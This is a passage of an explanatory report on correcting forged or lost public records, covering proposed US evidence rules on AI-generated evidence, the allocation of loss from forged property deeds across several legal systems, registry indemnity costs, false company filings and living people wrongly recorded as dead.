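On the day it declares a register lost, a government could order the tax office, the notaries' archive and the utility companies to put a copy of their records into immutable storage. An intruder who later planted a tax account in one of those systems would gain nothing. The attacker in Mexico read several government databases at once, which is why this precaution might be needed. The copies would not help if the intruder had planted the account before the loss, or if one attack had destroyed all these records together. Both the 60 or so databases that went down in Ukraine and the two buildings in Paris were exposed to a single event in this way.

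Poor and displaced families tend to have the weakest evidence of ownership, because they are less likely to have a mortgage, a lawyer's file or a registered inheritance. If courts simply demand better documents, many true owners will lose their claims. For these claims, an official could visit the land and question the neighbours separately. This costs more than reading a file, but the evidence is much harder to fake with software.

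### Court rules on AI-made evidence

American federal courts have no evidence rule written for AI, although the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has two drafts that deal with different problems.

The proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to evidence that a party openly presents as the product of AI without an expert witness. The public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's note. In May the committee decided not to advance the rule. It drafted a new version that would normally require an expert to explain how the system reached its result, and postponed that version for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking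 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

Rule 707 would not keep a forged deed out of court, because a forger would not disclose the use of AI. It could matter if a registry used AI to read a fire-damaged ledger or compare signatures and offered the result in court without an expert witness.

The second draft, Rule 901(c), does concern forgeries. At present, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find a document genuine. A deed at least 20 years old can qualify if it looks unsuspicious and was found where one would expect it, and a forger can arrange both. Under the draft, an opponent who claims that AI fabricated the document would first have to present evidence of this. The party relying on the document would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. Meeting one of the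 usual tests, such as the one for old documents, would no longer be enough.

The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) also noted. The question covered photographs, video and audio, so the result is weak evidence about forged deeds, and it leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed.

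Technical detection may not fill the gap. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee in October that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in future. It also lists warning signs that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has suggested to judges. Most of them, such as missing metadata or an absent original file, suit digital recordings, but a scan of a 1962 deed has no metadata from 1962 even if the deed is genuine. In a land case, the most useful sign would be independent evidence that contradicts the document, which again means records that someone else held before the loss.

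The draft would suit reconstitution poorly even if the committee adopted it. The federal rules do not bind state courts, which hear most disputes over land. The draft also relies on an opponent to object, and in a fraudulent reconstitution the true owner often doesn't know that the case exists.

Philippine law partly protects owners who never appear in court. The court has to notify the local registrar and the head of the land authority of every hearing, and its order becomes final only if neither appeals within 15 days after both have received it. Either official could therefore challenge a suspicious deed on an absent owner's behalf. Fifteen days is a short time to test old paper or search a bank's archive, so the checks would have to start when the petition arrives.

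## Correcting a false entry and deciding who bears the loss

Suppose a forger poses as Anna, sells her £400,000 house to Ben and disappears with the money. Ben, who suspected nothing, paid £100,000 from his savings and borrowed £300,000 from a bank, which took a mortgage on the house. Anna and Ben are both innocent and both want the house, and someone has to bear the £400,000 loss. The table shows the usual result once Ben has registered his purchase or recorded his deed.

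| System | Who gets the house | The bank's mortgage | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeds recording, United States | Anna | Void | Title insurers, or Ben and the bank if they have no insurance |
| Immediate indefeasibility, New Zealand and Australia | Ben | Valid | The state, which compensates Anna |
| Deferred indefeasibility, Ontario | Anna | Void if the bank could have avoided the fraud | Ben, the bank, their insurers or a provincial fund |
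| England, if Ben has moved in | Ben | Valid | The state, which compensates Anna |
| England, if Anna still lives there | Anna | Removed | The state, which compensates Ben and the bank |

### Title insurance in the United States

If the house is in an American county that records deeds, Anna keeps it. A forged deed is void, and recording it does not make it valid, even if Ben was honest. Since Ben never owned the house, he could not mortgage it. Anna may still have to pay a lawyer to get a court order clearing the false deed from the record.

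Ben has lost the house but still owes the bank, because he personally promised to repay the loan. Title insurance covers this risk. For a single premium, the insurer promises to defend the buyer's title and to pay for losses from defects that existed at purchase, including a forged deed. An owner's policy would pay Ben up to £400,000, enough to repay the loan and recover his savings.

Lenders usually require a separate policy that covers only the loan. If Ben has no policy of his own, the insurer pays the bank and may then take over the bank's claim against him. He could lose his £100,000 and still owe £300,000.

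The policy Anna bought years ago may not help her, because a standard policy doesn't cover a forgery committed later. Some homeowner's policies, which cost more, do cover later forgeries and also pay the owner's legal costs.

### Immediate indefeasibility

In New Zealand and Australia, Ben keeps the house because indefeasibility protects his registered title despite the forgery. Indefeasibility is called "immediate" if it protects the first innocent buyer, the one who dealt with the forger.

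In the leading case, Mrs Frazer forged her husband's signature on a mortgage over a New Zealand farm and did not repay the loan, so the lenders sold the farm to Mr Walker. France-Hudson writes in *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker* that Mr Frazer apparently knew nothing until a bailiff arrived to evict him. In 1967 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, decided *Frazer v Walker* in Walker's favour. It defined indefeasibility as an "immunity from attack by adverse claim to the land".

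A buyer who took part in the fraud has no such immunity. If the buyer is honest, like Ben, Anna can normally only claim compensation from the state, and some Australian jurisdictions expect her to pursue the forger first.

New Zealand softened the rule in 2017. A court can now give the land back if it would be "manifestly unjust" for the buyer to keep it, and the buyer can then claim compensation from the state. But forgery alone is not enough, and the court must refuse if money would properly address the injustice. Anna would have to apply within six months of when she discovered, or should have discovered, the transfer. She would also fail if Ben had already sold the house to another honest buyer. France-Hudson expects judges to use the power cautiously and thinks Walker would probably still win.

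### Ontario's deferred version

Deferred indefeasibility protects only people who buy after Ben. In *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), the Privy Council reasoned that people who deal with a forger "do not transact on the faith of the register" (quoted in *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility*, 1999). The register correctly showed that Anna owned the house, but Ben was wrong to believe the seller was Anna. If Ben later sold the house to Chloe, she would be dealing with the person named on the register, so she would keep it.

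Ontario wrote this distinction into its law in 2006. A fraudulent document has no effect even if it is registered, but honest documents registered afterwards remain valid, according to practicePRO's *You can rely on the register except when you can't* (2015). In a 2007 case, the province's Court of Appeal rejected a lender's argument that title should become valid as soon as it is registered, as Law Times reported in *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim*.

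The outcome is less clear for Ben's bank, which took its mortgage from Ben and not from the forger. The same question arose after a fraudster sold a Toronto rental house belonging to 88-year-old Paul Reviczky, using a forged power of attorney in the name of a nonexistent grandson. The buyer paid C$450,000, including C$300,000 borrowed from HSBC.

The buyer gave up the house, but HSBC argued that its mortgage was still valid because it was one step removed from the fraud. The judge disagreed, because the bank knew that the seller was using a power of attorney and the lawyer acting for both the bank and the buyer had never examined it. Reviczky got his house back free of the mortgage after about 18 months and more than C$30,000 in legal fees (Aaron, 2008, *House fraud decision rocks industry*). HSBC's title insurer had already paid the bank and could not recover the money from the province's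 compensation fund.

### England and the owner in possession

In England the result depends largely on who has possession of the house. Ben becomes its legal owner when he is registered, under section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*. Anna can then apply for rectification, which means correcting a mistake in a way that harms a registered owner's title.

If Ben is in possession of the house, Schedule 4 of the Act lets Anna get it back without his consent only if he helped cause the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or if leaving the register as it is would be unjust for some other reason. If he is not in possession, the court or registrar must correct the register unless there are exceptional circumstances.

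A family in north London lost their house under this rule. In 2010 someone forged a transfer of it to a couple who paid £440,000, partly with a Lloyds mortgage. The original owners applied for correction in 2012. Five years later a tribunal let the buyers keep the house because they were in possession and had taken proper care. The original owners put their own tribunal costs at almost £200,000, and they also had to pay costs to the buyers and the bank. They sued the registry for compensation too, but the High Court struck out their case after procedural failures, as Marsh (2019) explained in *Bakrania & Anor v Shah & Ors*, so owners who are entitled to compensation may still not receive it.

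If Anna still lives in her house, she should get it back. It used to be doubtful whether she could also remove the mortgage, since Ben was the registered owner when he granted it. In *Barclays Bank Plc v Guy* (2008), the Court of Appeal refused to let an owner challenge a bank's mortgage granted after a disputed transfer. But in *Gold Harp Properties Ltd v Macleod and Others* (2014), the court restored leases that the registry had wrongly removed, and ranked them ahead of a lease registered in the meantime. Schedule 4 allows a correction to change priorities "for the future", which the court read as allowing a restored right to rank ahead of a newer one. The same reasoning should free Anna's house from the mortgage.

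The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, wanted the Land Registration Act 2002 to state that later entries resulting from a mistake are also mistakes. According to Field Court Chambers' *The Law Commission's recommendations for updating the Land Registration Act 2002*, the Commission also proposed limiting most corrections to the first ten years.

A bank can sometimes keep its mortgage because of exceptional circumstances. In *Dhillon v Barclays Bank Plc & Anr* (2020), a judgment by Coulson, the Court of Appeal refused to remove one.

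### Who receives an indemnity

An indemnity is compensation from the state for a loss caused by a mistake in the register or by its correction. Claimants don't have to show that the registry caused the mistake or that anyone was at fault, according to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39*. They aren't entitled to an indemnity if they took part in the fraud or if their own carelessness caused the entire loss.

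If Ben keeps the house, Anna can claim its value, but Schedule 8 limits her claim to what the house was worth when the registry made the false entry. If prices have risen by a quarter since then, she receives at most £400,000, plus interest, for a house now worth £500,000. If Ben loses the house, he can claim up to its value just before the correction, £500,000, so the rule can leave the original owner worse off than the buyer.

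A lender can also claim compensation. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (Patten, 2015), a forger had mortgaged Mrs Rani's house for £64,500 while she was living there. The lender, Swift, agreed to remove the mortgage and asked the registry to compensate it. The registrar argued that Swift had lost nothing, because Mrs Rani's right as an occupier had always made the mortgage worthless.

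The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Schedule 8 treats an honest lender as though its mortgage had not been forged, so the registry had to pay £90,658.99. In *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017), HM Land Registry complained that "a simple question to the occupier" would have revealed the fraud.

### When the lawyers have to pay

If Anna discovers the fraud after Ben has paid but before the registry registers him, she keeps the house. The register contains no mistake, so Ben has no claim to an indemnity, and his best chance is to sue the lawyers.

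A company called Dreamvar paid £1.1 million for an empty London house. The seller was an impostor who had insisted on a quick sale. The fraud was discovered before registration, but the money had already gone, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Property fraud stop press*.

Dreamvar's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, had not been negligent, but they held the money on trust and could release it only for a genuine sale, which never took place. A court can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal refused to excuse Mishcon, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Disappointing Day for Legal Advisers Found Liable for Losses*. The impostor's solicitors were also liable for the full price, as Mondaq's *Solicitors as guarantors for conveyancing transactions* explains. The buyer's firm can seek a contribution from them, possibly for everything it paid.

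Both firms may therefore have to pay even if neither was negligent, as Rosling King noted in *Dispute Resolution Update* (2018). Lawyers understandably object to guaranteeing a seller's identity when a good forgery can deceive a careful person. But Ben cannot insure himself nearly as easily as a law firm can, and the seller's firm has the best opportunity to check who its client is. Honest clients bear the cost through higher fees.

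### Secure purchases or secure ownership

Immediate indefeasibility makes buying safer. Ben can pay for a house without investigating its history, and banks can lend more cheaply against land. Supporters add that Anna receives money, which fully compensates her if the house was only an investment.

Deferred indefeasibility and deeds recording make it safer to own land. Money cannot always make up for losing a home, and Anna had no part in the sale. Ben, his bank and their lawyers dealt with the forger and could have asked more questions. Making them bear the loss gives them a reason to ask them.

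That argument weakens if AI makes forged documents too convincing for a buyer to detect. But the rule can still encourage checks that do not depend on spotting a fake, such as writing to Anna at her registered address.

England's possession rule is a compromise that usually leaves the house with the person living there. It suits Mrs Rani but not someone who owns an empty house, since Ben may move in before the owner notices. Forgers already prefer empty properties. The law could protect absent owners for longer, for example by ignoring a buyer's possession during the first year after registration, but buyers would then not know for that year whether they could stay.

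The Swift decision also weakens a lender's reason to check its borrower, because the state pays if the mortgage is forged. The Law Commission considered limiting lenders' claims, as Mondaq reported in *Mortgagees take note*. Paying only lenders that took reasonable steps to verify the borrower's identity would encourage checks without taking anyone's home.

### A tenfold rise in successful forgeries

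England's guarantee currently costs very little. In 2025-26 HM Land Registry paid £2.44 million on 775 claims, most of them for the registry's own errors. Five fraud claims accounted for about £0.93 million of the total. The year before, it paid less than £400,000 on four fraud and forgery claims, according to the registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025).

The registry paid more for fraud in earlier years, averaging £5.76 million a year over the decade to 2016 (£57.6 million in total), according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission considers incentivising conveyancers to detect fraud*. The table multiplies both annual fraud figures by ten, leaves other claims unchanged and compares the totals with the registry's annual revenue of £500 million.

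| Scenario | Fraud payments a year | All indemnity payments | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £0.93 million | £2.44 million | 0.5% |
| Ten times the 2025-26 level | £9.3 million | £10.8 million | 2% |
| Ten times the average for the decade to 2016 | £57.6 million | £59.1 million | 12% |

The extra cost would be about £2 per application in the milder case and £12 in the more severe one, if spread over 4.6 million applications a year. The guarantee could continue in either case. The registry would have more trouble handling the disputes than finding the money, because each contested house may need years of hearings.

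If 13% of the £63 million in fraudulent applications that the registry helped prevent in 2025-26 had got through and led to claims, payments for fraud would have risen about tenfold, even with no more forgers.

The accounts also include a provision of £43.3 million for future payments. Of this, £9.6 million is for claims already received and £33.7 million is for mistakes that nobody has yet reported. The provision is an estimate of what the registry will owe, not a separate fund. In the worst scenarios the registry tested, the two parts would total £62.9 million. But those scenarios change the number of unreported claims, and the average cost of fraud claims, by only 10%, so they reveal little about a sudden wave of successful forgeries.

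The registry can try to recover its payments from those responsible, but it rarely gets much back. It recovered £112,192 in 2025-26, less than 5% of what it paid out.

### A breach that alters thousands of titles

A fund can plan for separate frauds, but one intruder could alter thousands of entries in a night. The registry can reverse most of those changes cheaply if it finds them before anyone buys or lends in reliance on them. The likely bill is

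L = n × v × s

where n is the number of altered titles, v is their average value and s is the share on which an innocent buyer has relied. Dividing the £9 trillion of property in England and Wales by 27 million titles gives an average of about £333,000. For 5,000 altered titles:

| Share relied on | Properties | Possible indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | £17 million |
| 10% | 500 | £167 million |
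| 100% | 5,000 | £1.67 billion |

The bill would exceed the £43.3 million provision after 130 average properties. The national government could pay even the largest figure, but a small insurer or a provincial fund might not be able to. At 10%, the registry would face a hundred times as many fraud claims as it paid in 2025-26.

The courts have also not yet decided whether an intruder's change counts as a "mistake" under the Act. English courts interpret the word broadly, and the registry accepts that it is liable for errors caused by other people's fraud. An owner would therefore have a good case, but Parliament could remove the doubt before a case arises.

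The registry's best protection is to reduce s by stopping sales of affected properties as soon as it discovers the breach. A law could also suspend the legal effect of any entry changed without an application until staff have checked it. Buyers would lose some certainty for a few weeks, but far fewer people would be in Ben's position.

### False company filings and people who relied on them

Removing a false director from a company register is usually simpler, because the entry did not make that person a director. A British company can ask Companies House to remove a forged filing, or apply to a court if the dispute is harder to resolve. If the filing itself had legal consequences, the Companies Act 2006 requires the court to weigh the company's interest in removing it against other people's interest in keeping it.

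Removing the false director's entry doesn't decide who bears the loss if a bank has already lent that person £50,000. Under English law, the company can usually refuse to repay a loan that it never authorised or received. The bank has a better argument if the real directors knew about the entry and did nothing, because they allowed the impostor to appear to act for the company.

European Union law gives more protection to people who rely on the register. Once a company has published the names of its representatives, it normally cannot use an irregularity in their appointment against an outsider who did not know of the irregularity. It is less certain that this rule binds a company to a director invented by someone unconnected with the company.

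A hijacked company can also lose its land where an individual would not. In *Froom v Lafontaine* (2023), someone had obtained a mortgage by fraudulently taking over a company's authority. Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the mortgage was not a "fraudulent instrument", according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal holds mortgage not fraudulent despite misappropriated corporate authority*, so Ontario's special protection did not apply. If Anna owned her house through a company, a forger might have more success impersonating its director than impersonating her.

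### Proving that you are alive

Civil registries often correct an entry by adding to it. In England and Wales, a registrar corrects a factual error in a birth or death entry with a note in the margin and leaves the original words visible. The person asking for the correction normally must supply evidence and a formal declaration. Serious disputes, such as those over who a child's parents are, may need a court decision.

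In the United States, a living person whom the Social Security Administration lists as dead has to visit one of its offices with original identity documents. The agency then provides a letter to show to banks and other organisations. If the false report came from a state's death register, the person must get that record corrected too. The agency has said that fewer than one in 300 of the roughly three million deaths reported each year are errors. That could mean up to 10,000 people a year.

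Time limits and other people's interests can make a false entry much harder to correct. In 2013 an Ohio judge told Donald Miller in court that he would remain legally dead. Miller had disappeared in the 1980s, a court had declared him dead in 1994, and state law allowed only three years to reverse the ruling. His former wife opposed a reversal because she might have had to repay benefits she had received after his supposed death.

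Relatives of Lal Bihari, a farmer in northern India, bribed an official to record him as dead so that they could take his land. He spent almost two decades trying to prove that he was alive before he regained his legal status in 1994. He also founded an association for others in the same position.

A fairer procedure would require less work from the victim. Once someone has proved their identity in person, the registry could immediately mark the death entry as disputed, and pensions and bank accounts could continue while staff investigate. The registry also knows which offices received the false report, so it could send them all the correction itself. It would still have to check the person's identity carefully, because an impostor could use the same procedure to have a dead person recorded as alive, then claim that person's pension or sell their house.
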